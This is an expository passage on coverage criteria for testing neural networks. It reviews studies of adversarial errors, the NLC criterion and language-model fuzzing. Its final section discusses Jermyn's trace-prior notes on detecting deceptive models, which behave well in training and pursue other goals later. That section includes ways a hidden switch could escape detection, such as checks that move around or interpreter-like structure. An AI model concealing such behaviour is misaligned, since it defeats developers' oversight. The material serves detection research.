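A shorter list of neurons matches more images but can be too weak for the proof. When Geng and colleagues kept only the neurons that behaved the same way for every training image of a 1, the list matched 99 per cent of the test images, but the proof failed. With the 99 per cent rule, they also proved that no input can match the lists for two different digits.

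The method worked less well on small colour photographs. Neurons that agreed on every training image of a class did not yield a usable list, so Geng and colleagues loosened the rule and considered only inputs near a given photograph. They took seven photographs for which earlier work had found adversarial examples and tried to rule out one particular wrong answer for each. When they required 90 per cent agreement, they succeeded for six within a small distance and for three within a distance ten times as large.

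Many of the neurons on these lists were unnecessary. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) went through the lists one neuron at a time, dropping each if Marabou could still complete the proof without it. The digit recogniser had 1,024 hidden neurons.

| Digit | Neurons on the full list | Neurons after dropping | Test images matched, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
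| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5%, 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1%, 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2%, 97.5% |

The 70.1 per cent for the digit 1 is lower than the 84 per cent in the earlier paper, although the method was the same. Dropping neurons gives a large improvement by either figure. In a 128-neuron network that classified breast tumours, about 30 neurons were enough for each diagnosis.

VGG-19, a large image classifier, was too big for the verifier. For this network, Geng and colleagues estimated which neurons mattered and then made a hundred adversarial examples of each photograph they tested. None of these matched the pattern for the original class. This is encouraging but much weaker than a proof, because the attacks aimed only to change the answer. An attacker who knew the pattern could try to preserve it while changing the answer.

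Even a proof shows only what the network will answer, and that answer can be wrong. In the first study, between one and four test images of other digits matched each digit's full list, except the list for 1. If a list guarantees the answer 4, the network will misread any other digit that matches it.

### From determining an answer to explaining it

An activation pattern can determine the network's answer without explaining it. Nearly every image has its own pattern, so a table listing each pattern with the network's answer would reproduce those answers almost perfectly, but so would a table that used the images' file names instead. The more informative results distinguish learned patterns from arbitrary ones. They include the gain of more than 12 points over random gates and the proofs that hold for nearly all the images of a digit.

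The activation pattern also cannot replace the arithmetic, because the network needs magnitudes to compute the pattern. In the small network with two hidden layers, the inputs (0.1, 1) and (0.2, 1) produce the same signs in the first layer, but the outputs are 1.4, 0 and 0.9 for the first input and 1.8, 0 and 0.8 for the second. The middle neuron of the next layer has weights 3, 6 and −5, so its sum is −0.3 for the first input, which turns it off, and 1.4 for the second, which turns it on. This difference comes only from the magnitudes in the first layer.

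A program's path and a network's activation pattern both depend on the values being computed. In a program, each branch has an explicit condition, such as an income below 12,000, so we can learn something from the path about the reason for the result. An activation pattern is only a list of yeses and noes, without the conditions. We can write down the condition for each neuron, but it is usually a test on a weighted sum of hundreds of other neurons' outputs.

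Similarity also works differently in networks and programs. Two runs of a login program can agree at 99 of 100 branches and still have opposite results, because the remaining branch checks the password. The nearest-neighbour classifier, however, relies on inputs with mostly the same signs usually belonging to the same class. The theorem about shared chains likewise depends on how many chains two inputs share, not on whether they share all of them. Göring and colleagues argue that signs matter more than magnitudes because thousands of neurons each change the score slightly. If so, the answer depends on their combined effect, and changing a typical neuron's sign rarely alters it.

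The shortened lists come closest to explaining an answer as a set of conditions, because the verifier has confirmed that the conditions suffice and nearly every image of the digit meets them. But the lists still contain about 500 neurons, and Geng and colleagues leave the question of what those neurons respond to for later research.

Another approach is to build networks whose conditions are easier to read. In the later paper, Lakshminarayanan and Singh removed the ReLUs from the network that controls the gates, so that each gate depends on a single weighted sum of the pixel values. These networks achieved more than 83.5 per cent of the performance of leading ReLU networks on small photographs. Anyone can write out each gate's condition, but it still involves up to 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, and may not correspond to anything a person would recognise in the picture.

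## Whether higher coverage finds more errors

Testers adopt a coverage measure because they expect tests with higher coverage to catch more errors. Researchers have been checking whether this holds for neural networks since about 2019. Their results depend heavily on what they count as an error and how they raise coverage.

### What a fault is in a network

People who test networks use the word "fault" loosely, for both wrong outputs and the defects that cause them. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) list these kinds of fault: adversarial examples, ordinary wrong answers, mistakes in the code that builds the network, and badly chosen training settings. They point out that coverage studies have relied almost entirely on adversarial examples.

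Coding mistakes and bad settings are faults in the strict sense, but they are located in the training program. If a developer makes the training steps too large, the mistake affects every weight in the network, so a test of the finished network doesn't have to reach a particular neuron to expose it.

A wrong answer usually has no location at all. The three-neuron network computes h1 + h2 − 2h3, and when all three neurons are on, it chooses the positive class if x + y is above 2/3. Suppose the correct cut-off is 0.8. The network then misclassifies (0.37, 0.37), where its output is 0.22. Any of these changes would move the cut-off to 0.8:

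- changing h3's outgoing weight from −2 to −4
- changing the outgoing weights of h1 and h2 from 1 to 0.5
- giving the output a bias of −0.4

We could double h3's weight or halve the other two. The first network's output is always exactly twice the second's, so both assign every input to the same class. We therefore can't say which of the original weights was wrong.

The test (0.25, 0.25) uses all these weights and still passes. In Voas and Miller's terms, every test with this activation pattern reaches the fault. Whether a test fails depends on which side of the misplaced boundary its input lies on, and the number of active neurons does not measure that.

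Some faults in networks can be traced to one place. If a neuron stays off in every test, its outgoing weights remain untested. The numerical error that Odena and Goodfellow found came from one badly written formula. But when thousands of neurons each shift a score slightly, a wrong answer is more likely to come from a small error in the total than from one faulty part.

Tests with high coverage might find more errors only because they are more varied. To show that coverage itself helps, an experiment has to control for variety, the number of tests and any direct search for errors.

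### The disputes of 2019 to 2022

The early evidence did not show whether seeking higher coverage finds more errors. Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to ordinary test images and found that coverage rose under most of their criteria. This suggests that adding inputs that cause errors raises coverage, which is the reverse of what a tester needs to know. Adding the same number of harmless new images might also have raised it.

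In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) made two objections. The first was that coverage criteria divide the possible inputs into very small groups. Adversarial examples turn up throughout these groups, while natural inputs are far too sparse to fill them, so a tester who reaches a new group has little reason to expect more errors there than in the groups already tested. The second was that tools with high coverage had found errors because they were searching for adversarial examples, and that the coverage itself probably contributed little. The DeepXplore experiment fits this, since the tool found fewer disagreements when Pei and colleagues also set it to raise coverage.

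A much larger experiment followed. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, took two standard methods of making adversarial examples and added a third goal to each. One method looks for a small change that makes the network give a wrong answer. In simplified form, the extended version looks for the change that minimises

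attack loss + size of the change + λ · unevenness of the activations

The attack loss is low when the network gives a wrong answer. The last term is low when the neurons in a layer have similar outputs, so lowering it brings inactive neurons above the coverage threshold. Varying λ from 0 to 100,000 changed how much weight coverage had in the search. The experiment produced 2,095 test suites for eight networks, six that classified images and two that steered a car. Each suite had 100 images, so suite size could not explain the results.

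One study calculated the correlation between a test suite's neuron coverage and the share of its images that fooled the network, for each combination of network, attack and coverage threshold. Only 2 of the 64 combinations had a strong positive correlation, defined in the study as at least 0.7, and 33 had a negative correlation. Both strong correlations came from the same digit recogniser under the same attack, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0, the correlation for that network and attack was −0.67.

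The count of two out of 64 makes the result look more one-sided than it is, because a correlation of 0.5 counts as a failure. For one photograph recogniser, five of the eight correlations were between 0.5 and 0.6. The design also puts coverage at a disadvantage, because an attack that must also even out the activations has less freedom to change the network's answer. On average, attacks succeeded on 65 per cent of images when λ was 0 and on 35 per cent at its highest setting. The experiment therefore shows that maximising neuron coverage is a poor way to construct errors, but it is weaker evidence about whether coverage helps a tester choose which ordinary images to try next.

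The side effects of higher coverage are harder to dismiss. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured how much the altered photographs differed from the originals in their overall statistics. In 24 of 32 combinations, suites with higher coverage differed more, although many of the correlations were too uncertain to rely on. They also examined images made by DeepXplore and by DeepTest, another tool guided by neuron coverage. Many driving scenes had become completely white but still had the original steering angle as the correct answer, so steering wrongly on them is not a mistake that anyone could fix.

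Raising coverage can also make a test suite less varied. Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 300 images of handwritten digits, 30 of each digit, that the network classified correctly. After they altered the images to raise neuron coverage by about 40 per cent, the network classified 45 per cent of them as 8s. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the search could raise coverage by altering images until the network classified them as 8s.

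They warn against making neuron coverage the objective, though they do not call it useless. Inozemtseva and Holmes had reached a similar conclusion about code coverage.

In the same year, Shenao Yan, Guanhong Tao and colleagues compared coverage-driven test generation with gradient-based attacks, which calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, then alter the image to push the network towards a wrong answer. The gradient-based attacks found more errors, and retraining on the resulting images made the networks more robust. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the study in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* with a larger network, higher-resolution images and more ways of generating tests, and reached the same conclusion.

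In one result that favours the coverage-driven tools, retraining a network on gradient-based examples did not repair the errors those tools had found. The original study attributed this to the kinds of change the tools could make to an image, since gradient-based attacks can use only changes that vary smoothly. But when Yang and colleagues restricted the coverage-driven tools to smooth changes as well, retraining still did not repair the errors. The tools find fewer errors than gradient-based attacks do, but some of those errors are evidently of a different kind. This doesn't show that coverage led the tools to them, because the tools also differ from gradient-based attacks in how they choose and combine changes.

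Other researchers defended coverage as one measure among several. Ming Yan, Junjie Chen and colleagues (2020) found that structural coverage, which records what happens inside the network, complements measures of how much a test differs from the training data. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, recommend combining structural measures with ones that do not depend on the network's structure. Developers retrain networks often, and measuring structural coverage again each time can take a lot of work.

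### Neural Coverage

Yuan, Pang and Wang replied differently. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2023), they argued that the idea was sound but the criteria were too crude, and they set out eight requirements for a better criterion. It should use a neuron's exact output rather than just whether that output passes a threshold, and account for how the neurons in a layer vary together. It should reflect the shape of the distribution of their outputs, including where the outputs are dense or sparse, and be able to use the training data. It should also be quick to calculate with matrices, allow updates as new tests arrive, and not require anyone to choose settings such as a threshold.

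Their criterion, Neural Coverage or NLC, uses covariance. The covariance of two neurons a and b over a set of tests is

cov(a, b) = average of (a − mean of a) × (b − mean of b)

It is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its output spreads. For a layer with m neurons,

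NLC of the layer = (sum of |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)| over all i and j) / m²

The NLC of the network is the sum over its layers.

The hidden neurons in the three-neuron network output 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 for the test (0.25, 0.25), and 0.6, 0.6 and 0 for the test (0.6, 0.6). Their variances are about 0.031, 0.031 and 0.063. The covariance of h1 and h2 is 0.031, and each has a covariance of −0.044 with h3. The absolute values of the variances and covariances add up to 0.36, counting each pair in both orders, so the NLC of the hidden layer is 0.36/9 = 0.04. If both tests were (0.25, 0.25), the NLC would be zero.

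Yuan and colleagues also tried to answer the objection that coverage responds to any altered image, whether or not the network gets it wrong. They took 1,000 test photographs and applied adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answers. They thought these images should have lower coverage than the 10,000 original test photographs, since there were fewer of them and none caused a mistake. Coverage was lower only under NLC. Under the other criteria it was higher, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that those criteria respond to the alteration rather than to errors.

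### When more tests mean less coverage

Kim and colleagues argue that NLC isn't a coverage criterion, because it lacks three properties that people take for granted in coverage criteria for ordinary software.

The most basic is monotonicity, which means that adding tests never lowers coverage. Formally, if test suite X is contained in test suite Y, then f(X) ≤ f(Y). Any criterion that ticks off a list of things to reach has this property, because a later test cannot undo what an earlier one reached. NLC does not have it. Suppose two tests make a neuron output +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. If we add two tests with outputs of +5 and −5, the variance falls to

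(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5

The larger suite finds every error that the smaller one finds, and it may find more. In the three-neuron network, adding the test (0.4, 0.4) to the earlier pair also lowers the layer's NLC, from 0.04 to about 0.027, although this test lies closer to the boundary between the classes than either of the others.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and proposed updating the score only when a new test raises it. The score then never drops, but it depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the variance is 25, adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5, and the suite keeps all four tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the variance is already 100, so adding +5 and −5 doesn't raise it and the score stays at 100.

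To measure this effect, Kim and colleagues shuffled standard sets of test photographs 20 times and recalculated NLC for three image recognisers. On small photographs, the lowest score was between 0.84 and 4.22 per cent below the highest. On larger photographs, the gap was between 7.46 and 10.42 per cent. A 5 per cent difference between two suites' scores might therefore reflect only the order in which the computer read the files. Averaging over many shuffles would reduce the problem but require repeating the calculation.

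NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester cannot express it as a percentage. Yuan and colleagues replied that coverage in networks is not directly comparable to coverage in software, and that developers should make the score as high as they can. Kim and colleagues accept this for programs that generate tests automatically and use the score to guide their search. But a developer who has to decide when to stop testing learns little from a score of 3.1 without knowing whether 4 or 400 is possible.

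These defects follow from the requirements that made NLC attractive. Thresholds discard information about the exact outputs, but they also create a fixed list of targets, which gives a criterion monotonicity, order independence and a natural stopping point. The developers of surprise coverage faced the same choice. Their measure of how unfamiliar a test is also had no limit, so they set a lower and an upper bound and divided the range between them into buckets. Kim and colleagues think a continuous criterion might still work if it measured something like the volume that the tests occupy, since adding tests cannot shrink that volume.

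They have two further complaints about the formula. Adding up absolute values hides how the neurons are related. Their example uses these covariance matrices for three neurons:

| | Chain | Direct link |
|---|---|---|
| Covariances of n1 | 4, 1, 0 | 4, 0, 2 |
| Covariances of n2 | 1, 4, 1 | 0, 4, 0 |
| Covariances of n3 | 0, 1, 4 | 2, 0, 4 |
| Sum of absolute values | 16 | 16 |
| Determinant | 56 | 48 |

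In the chain, n2 varies with both of its neighbours. In the other matrix, n1 and n3 vary together and n2 is independent of them. NLC gives both the same score. The determinant, a standard measure of the overall spread of several linked quantities, differs between the two. Kim and colleagues suggest it as an improvement, though they acknowledge that it would take more computing and would not solve the problems above. Another weakness is that the determinant is zero if even one neuron in a ReLU layer stays off in every test, or if the tests do not outnumber the neurons in the layer, so many quite different suites would score zero.

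The other complaint is about the sum over layers. In every network and set of photographs they tried, the last layer supplied more than 89 per cent of the total. Yuan and colleagues meant the score to reflect all the layers, but in these networks it mostly measures the last one. Kim and colleagues recommend a separate figure for each layer, much as software coverage reports give one for each file. The drawback is that one suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, with no overall winner.

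### Coverage, diversity and finding faults

Even a criterion with the right mathematical properties needs an independent test. Yuan and colleagues checked whether theirs ranked test suites in an order they had fixed in advance. To test it on diversity, they compared 10,000 real photographs with two sets of noisy copies made from 100 photographs. One set of copies was the same size as the real set, and the other was ten times as large. They expected the real photographs to have the highest coverage and the smaller set of copies the lowest.

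Kim and colleagues object that images can be diverse to a network without looking diverse to a person. Noisy copies that look identical to a person may produce quite different activations, as adversarial examples do. They compared how often neurons took each range of values on the full test set and on noisy copies of 100 photographs. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, copies of 100 well-chosen photographs were only 0.00008 from the full set, copies of 100 random photographs averaged 0.00006, and copies of 100 similar photographs were 0.011 away. A small set can therefore reproduce the overall mix of activations, but this does not show that it contains as much variety. An average over all the images does not record which activations occur together in one image, so two suites can have the same average while one contains far fewer distinct cases.

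Their objection to using coverage as a measure of fault detection is stronger. A single input that crashes a program reveals a fault, but it probably covers less code than a thousand inputs that run correctly. Similarly, a test suite of only adversarial examples may reveal many errors while leaving most ordinary cases untested. A coverage criterion that gives this suite a low score may be working correctly.

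They also doubt that adversarial changes are worthless when they don't change the network's answer, since such changes may move an image closer to the boundary between classes, where a slightly different network would answer differently. To check, they used DeepCrime, which introduces mistakes that developers typically make, to create 101 faulty versions of an image recogniser. The ordinary test photographs exposed 44 of them, and altered photographs that had kept their original answers exposed 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better tests, but it is evidence against Yuan and colleagues' assumption that they are clearly worse.

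Kim and colleagues would rather compare criteria on deliberately planted faults or, better still, on developers' real mistakes, though no comprehensive collection of these exists. They also suggest building a series of test suites in which each contains the one before. The order of the suites is then not in doubt for any monotonic criterion, and researchers can compare how sharply different criteria respond as the suites get stronger.

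### Tests on language models

Almost all the work above concerns images. Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on language models and included the comparison that the early studies lacked. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. The noise samples contained changes to letters or words that left the answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How". The error samples contained similar changes that made the model answer wrongly, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If coverage detects errors, adding the error samples should raise it clearly more than adding the noise samples.

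Adding error samples raised coverage under nearly every criterion. In Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, one set raised boundary coverage from 45 to 67.5 per cent. But noise samples had almost the same effect. The table gives the increase in percentage points, noise first and errors second. Decoder-only models, such as Llama-2, generate text from left to right. Encoder-only models process a whole text at once, and encoder-decoder models combine the two designs.

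| Criterion | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9, 4.1 | 2.4, 2.6 | 2.8, 3.0 |
| 100 sections per neuron | 3.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.9 | 4.2, 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6, 22.1 | 19.3, 19.8 | 20.8, 19.9 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8, 22.6 | 19.4, 20.1 | 20.6, 20.9 |

Ren and colleagues report that inputs that caused errors raised coverage more than noisy inputs did, by an average of 0.32 percentage points in their summary and 0.28 in their detailed results. Many of the individual differences were statistically significant, so the effect is probably real, but it is too small to help a tester recognise a test suite that finds errors. Most of the rise in coverage that earlier studies credited to adversarial examples may have come just from giving the network new inputs.

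The way Ren and colleagues measured coverage may be part of the reason. They averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text before comparing it with the threshold. If one misspelt word triggers the mistake, a neuron may respond strongly to that word and hardly at all to the other thirty, and the average will hide the response. Ren and colleagues suggest studying particular tokens or layers, mainly to save computing time.

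Coverage did much better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues repeated the diversity test of Yuan and colleagues with real texts and altered copies of a small sample. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations for classification and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarising. NLC, in its original and updated forms, accounted for about half the failures. Most of the others involved low thresholds, where coverage was already too close to 100 per cent to rise further.

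They also compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts split equally between two classes. Coverage increased in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. Part of this increase is almost automatic, because a larger sample from the same class can hardly have less coverage under a monotonic criterion. The comparison between the two sets of 5,000 is more informative because only the mix of classes differs, and coverage was nearly always higher for the two-class set.

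This result is compatible with the experiment in which raising coverage turned nearly half the digits into 8s, because Ren and colleagues measured coverage on texts they had chosen for other reasons, whereas Harel-Canada and colleagues altered images to increase it. Coverage can be a fair sign of variety among natural inputs but stop being one as soon as a program tries to maximise it. It is therefore more promising for selecting existing inputs than for generating new ones. Ren and colleagues suggest, for example, that a team able to label only a few hundred texts could use coverage to pick a balanced set.

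The last experiment used coverage to guide a fuzzer. The fuzzer started with 1,000 texts and replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses or repeated words until it had produced 10,000 new texts. Whenever a new text raised coverage without causing an error, the fuzzer kept it for further changes.

| Guidance | Texts that caused an error, out of 10,000 | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | none |
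| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The abstract gives the gain from all three criteria together as 4.56 per cent, which matches these counts if read as percentage points. The introduction gives 3.35 per cent, which matches none of the detailed results. Neuron coverage alone found 15 more errors than no guidance, a difference that chance could easily produce. The three criteria together found 456 more, an increase of 29 per cent. The combined criteria also did more damage in translation and summarising. BLEU, a score for how closely a text matches a reference version, fell by 10.65 per cent instead of 7.11 per cent, but the guidance added more than two hours of computing.

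Coverage may not be the cause of these gains. The unguided version changed only the original texts, while the guided version went on changing texts it had already changed. Its texts could therefore drift further from the originals, and a text with five alterations is more likely to confuse a model than a text with one. Using three criteria also creates more grounds for keeping a text, so the fuzzer may keep more of them for another round. A fairer comparison would have an unguided fuzzer keep the same number of texts, chosen at random, and would run both fuzzers for the same amount of time, since one that does not measure coverage can try more texts.

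The results were similar for models with between 110 million and 7 billion parameters, but today's leading models are far larger. Ren and colleagues also left prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text a model reads, to later research. Jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's refusals, can be fluent and free of spelling mistakes, and they may well put a model into an unusual internal state that a coverage measure would count as new. A harmless but eccentric request, such as a recipe in the style of a legal contract, might do the same. To show that coverage picks out jailbreaks, researchers would have to compare them with harmless prompts that are just as unusual, as Ren and colleagues did when they compared errors with noise.

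## Parts of a model that training never exercised

A tester can record which neurons a set of tests switches on, and a developer can keep the same record while a model trains. Adam Jermyn proposed keeping this training record in *Training Trace Priors*, working notes from mid-2022 about deceptive models, which behave as their developers want during training and pursue some other goal afterwards. Ordinary tests would probably miss such a model because it does well on anything that resembles its training.

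### The argument from idle parts

The argument has four steps:

1. A deceptive model behaves well in training and badly on some later inputs.
2. To do this, it needs parts that determine when to switch from one to the other.
3. Those parts never triggered in training. If they had, the loss would have risen and training would have changed the model.
4. A part that never triggered in training is therefore suspect, and developers should prefer models without such parts.

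A prior is a preference among models that applies before anyone checks how well they fit the data. A training trace records what each internal part of a model did on each training example. A training trace prior is a preference for models whose internal parts were all exercised on the training data.

A part that checks whether to switch has to run on every input, including every training input, but during training the check never comes out as yes. Finding such a part therefore means looking for one whose output never changes during training, such as a ReLU neuron whose sum is always negative, rather than one that the computer skips.

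The suspicion is well founded for such a neuron. While a ReLU neuron is off, a small change to its weights doesn't change the loss, so the loss provides no gradient to adjust them. No training example has ever corrected what the neuron would do if it came on. The only firm inference from code coverage is the equivalent one, that no test has checked what the unexecuted code would do if it ran.

### Scoring the gates of a circuit

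Jermyn works with Boolean circuits, which are simpler than neural networks because each gate outputs only 0 or 1. Here is a circuit that controls a door:

```
access = card AND pin
fire   = smoke AND heat
late   = weekend AND night
open   = access OR fire OR late
```

Suppose that of 1,000 training examples, 280 fall on weekends and 330 at night, but none on a weekend night. The circuit gives the right answer for all of them, but on a weekend night it opens the door to anyone.

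The first version of the prior scores each gate by its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its output is. If p is the share of training examples on which the gate outputs 1, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A gate's entropy is 1 if it outputs 1 half the time and 0 if its output never changes. The prior favours circuits whose gates have high entropy.

The second version only asks that each gate output 1 at least q times and 0 at least q times over the last N examples, where q is much smaller than N. A smooth penalty with nearly the same effect is

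penalty = pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ

with m set to about N/q. It is close to 0 for most values of p and rises steeply to 1 as the gate becomes constant. With N = 1,000 and q = 10, m is 100, and the door circuit scores as follows:

| Gate | Examples with output 1 | Entropy | Smooth penalty | At least 10 of each output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| access | 600 | 0.97 | 0.00 | yes |
| fire | 12 | 0.09 | 0.30 | yes |
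| late | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | no |
| open | 607 | 0.97 | 0.00 | yes |

The faulty gate gets the worst score in both versions. The rule with q is branch coverage for gates, except that it requires q visits to each side instead of one. It is stricter than neuron coverage, which never requires a neuron to be off.

Jermyn treats q as a safety setting. With a larger q, the developer needs to see more examples of each output before trusting the gate. If q stays fixed and the training data grow, the rule accepts rarer behaviour, because a gate that comes on only once in 100,000 examples will come on about ten times in a million.

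Neither version is enough on its own to determine a circuit. Any number of circuits of any size can have busy gates, so the prior has to be added as an extra penalty to another preference, such as one for small circuits. Some circuits need an input that is always 0 or always 1, and Jermyn exempts these constant wires.

For a neural network, Jermyn suggests strengthening all of a neuron's outgoing weights the first q times it is on and the first q times it is off. Only recent examples should count, because a neuron that was on early in training, when the weights were still close to random, was part of a very different network.

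### Rare events and familiar rules

The problem with the entropy version is that it scores the fire gate at 0.09, close to the faulty gate's score, even though the circuit should open the door in a fire. Jermyn gives the example of an image classifier with one part for cats and another for dogs. If the training data has far more cats than dogs, the dog part is mostly idle and lowers the score. Training hard to raise the score could tangle the two parts together, which would make the model harder to inspect and no safer.

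The rule with q answers this objection for dogs, but it works less well for events that are both rare and important. With q = 20, the fire gate fails. A similar rule would have counted against the error-handling code that Dupuy and Leveson's first satellite tests missed, even though the satellite needs that code. It is more sensible to add examples that exercise an idle part of this kind than to apply a penalty, which might remove it.

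A commenter on the notes doubted that bad behaviour requires parts of the model that were idle in training. Suppose a model trains on sums such as 1 + 3, 3 + 7, 2 + 5 and 2 + 6, where both numbers have one digit and the smaller one comes first. Someone then enters 10 + 2, and the model answers 12. Although no input like this appeared in training, the model may have applied the same algorithm as before, without activating any part for the first time. Deception could also come from a familiar rule applied in unfamiliar circumstances. For example, a model that has learned to finish its tasks with whatever access it has might do no harm in training, where it has little access, but a great deal of harm once someone gives it more.

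Jermyn replied that a model without hidden behaviours, "suitably defined", can't be deceptive, and that a good enough definition would therefore give developers a way to approach the problem. That is true, but the argument depends entirely on the definition. A count of gate outputs is not good enough, because even the three-neuron network can change its answer while all its neurons stay on.

### What the counts leave out

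A gate's record is informative only if the gate plays the same role on every input. Jermyn points out that a model might evaluate a decision in different places for different inputs. The decision could then be no on every training example without any single gate having a constant output, because each gate also takes part in other computations that vary. Jermyn calls this "a very big problem" because a model needs only a little extra complexity to do it.

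Counting ones and zeros also gives little information about what a circuit computes. One commenter mentioned Day & Night, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The rule treats on and off cells symmetrically, yet the grid can carry out any computation, given enough room. The commenter also argued that a network could have every neuron on for half of the network's inputs, whatever it was computing. Jermyn agreed but replied that the design under discussion needs about twice as many gates, so a penalty on size would discourage it. Jermyn was more worried about less obvious designs that need only a few extra gates.

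Recording pairs of gates would help somewhat. Each pair has four possible combinations of outputs, and a combination that never occurs in training would be suspect even if both gates vary. The red-nose failure depends on such a combination. But many combinations are missing for harmless reasons. Two gates that compute the same thing never differ, so the rule would flag any duplication. The amount to record also grows fast, since a circuit of 1,000 gates has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Recording pairs also doesn't help if the location of a decision in the circuit keeps changing.

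### Training under the penalty

Choosing among finished circuits is very different from training a network by gradient descent, which improves random starting weights in small steps. One commenter imagined a network that sees only photographs of dogs and just has to learn to answer "dog" every time. But at the start, its random weights might give one photograph a 1 per cent chance of being a dog and another 99.76 per cent. To bring every answer up to 100 per cent, training has to inhibit some neurons and activate others, and a penalty that pushes each neuron to be active half the time works against these changes.

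With a strong enough penalty, the network might learn nothing. Or it might first drift to weights that satisfied the penalty in some roundabout way, and only then start to learn the task. In that case honest and deceptive models would both have satisfied the penalty before learning anything, so the penalty would no longer favour one over the other.

Jermyn replied that this was a reason to prefer the rule with q, which does not push the outputs towards an even split. That is only a partial answer, because a neuron that training has rightly switched off for good still breaks the milder rule. The rule also depends on counts, which a tiny change to a weight usually leaves unchanged, so gradient descent usually has no direction to follow. The two discussed an evolutionary search instead, in which a program makes random changes to networks and keeps the better ones. Jermyn conceded that a preference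 that behaves reasonably for circuits can behave very badly as a penalty on networks. Someone choosing among circuits can pick a constant wire that always answers "dog", but gradient descent can't reach that solution in one step.

Weight decay, which is already common, may be a simpler way to remove idle parts, as another commenter suggested. Each training step shrinks every weight slightly, and only weights that help reduce the loss grow back. If a weight shrinks by 0.01 per cent per step and nothing restores it, about 1/22,000 of it remains after 100,000 steps. A ReLU neuron that is off for every training example gets no gradient from the loss, so decay should shrink its weights toward zero.

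But weight decay will not remove a part that helps with ordinary tasks and also causes harm elsewhere, and the commenter found that case more frightening. Jermyn was again concerned about a check that moves around, because all the weights that carry it out would be in use on some inputs. The commenter asked why training would produce such a check, when every copy uses up weights and decay penalizes them. Jermyn answered with the example of an interpreter, which involves no scheming by the model.

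### The interpreter objection

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs by reading their instructions as data. Python, for instance, runs through one. The interpreter below understands three instructions:

```
function run(script, x)
1   for each instruction in script
2       if it is "add n"
3           set x to x + n
4       if it is "double"
5           set x to 2 * x
6       if it is "skip unless x > n"
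7           if x is not above n
8               pass over the next instruction
9   return x
```

And here is a script for it to run:

```
1   add 3
2   skip unless x > 10
3   double
4   skip unless x > 1000
5   add 7
```

Two tests, x = 5 and x = 20, return 8 and 46. In the first, the interpreter skips "double" and the last line. In the second, it runs "double" and skips only the last line. If the last line is a mistake, an input of 500 would expose it, because the script returns 1,013 when it should return 1,006.

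| Program | Lines run by the two tests | Branch outcomes taken |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | 9 of 9 | 10 of 10 |
| Script | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 |

The interpreter has full coverage even though part of the script has never run. Line 7 of the interpreter handles both of the script's conditions. It counts as fully covered because the first condition has come out both ways, although the second has come out only one way. Line 3 of the interpreter ran for "add 3", so it counts as covered although "add 7" never ran. More tests with small inputs would raise every count without covering anything new.

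A developer who measured only the interpreter would also struggle to tell a harmful script from a harmless one, since both can use the same operations in similar numbers. A commenter compared this to attacks that string together fragments of code already installed on a computer. Someone who watched only which fragments ran would see little besides ordinary software.

In Jermyn's example, a network learns to work as a row of similar units, each of which carries out one line of a program in a language that developed during training. This arrangement could be useful for ordinary tasks. If the program contains a loop, the number of units the loop takes up depends on the input, which shifts every later line along the row. Suppose a three-line loop starts at the first unit and a condition comes directly after it. The fourth unit handles the condition after one pass, the seventh after two and the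 tenth after three. The condition may never have been true in training, but each of these units has also handled other lines, so none of them appears unused.

The objection deserves to be taken seriously even if networks contain nothing so tidy. A language model that follows written requests already treats instructions as data, and it uses the same weights to write a recipe and to write computer code. Large parts of a model are also very easy to cover fully. A little ordinary text can activate almost every expert in a mixture-of-experts model, but a developer learns almost nothing from this about what the experts would do together on other text.

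People who test Python programs avoid the problem by measuring coverage of the script rather than the interpreter, which they can do because they have the script. To do the same for a network, someone would first have to work out from the weights and activations what the instructions are. This is far harder than counting which neurons activated, and anyone who managed it could probably read the suspicious condition directly.

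### A few bits of selection

Jermyn estimates that trace priors provide "at least a few bits of optimization away from deception". A bit is a factor of two. Suppose that among the models that fit the training data equally well, training is a thousand times as likely to produce a deceptive one as an honest one, a ratio of about ten bits. A prior worth three bits would reduce that ratio to 125. Jermyn thinks the versions described in the notes are probably not very helpful on their own, and hopes that someone will find a stronger version.

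"A few bits" is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it seems about right for what the method can detect. The method would catch the door circuit, where the faulty condition has its own gate. It would miss a condition that moves around or a familiar rule that has bad results in new circumstances. A developer learns where to look from finding an idle part, but learns much less from finding none.

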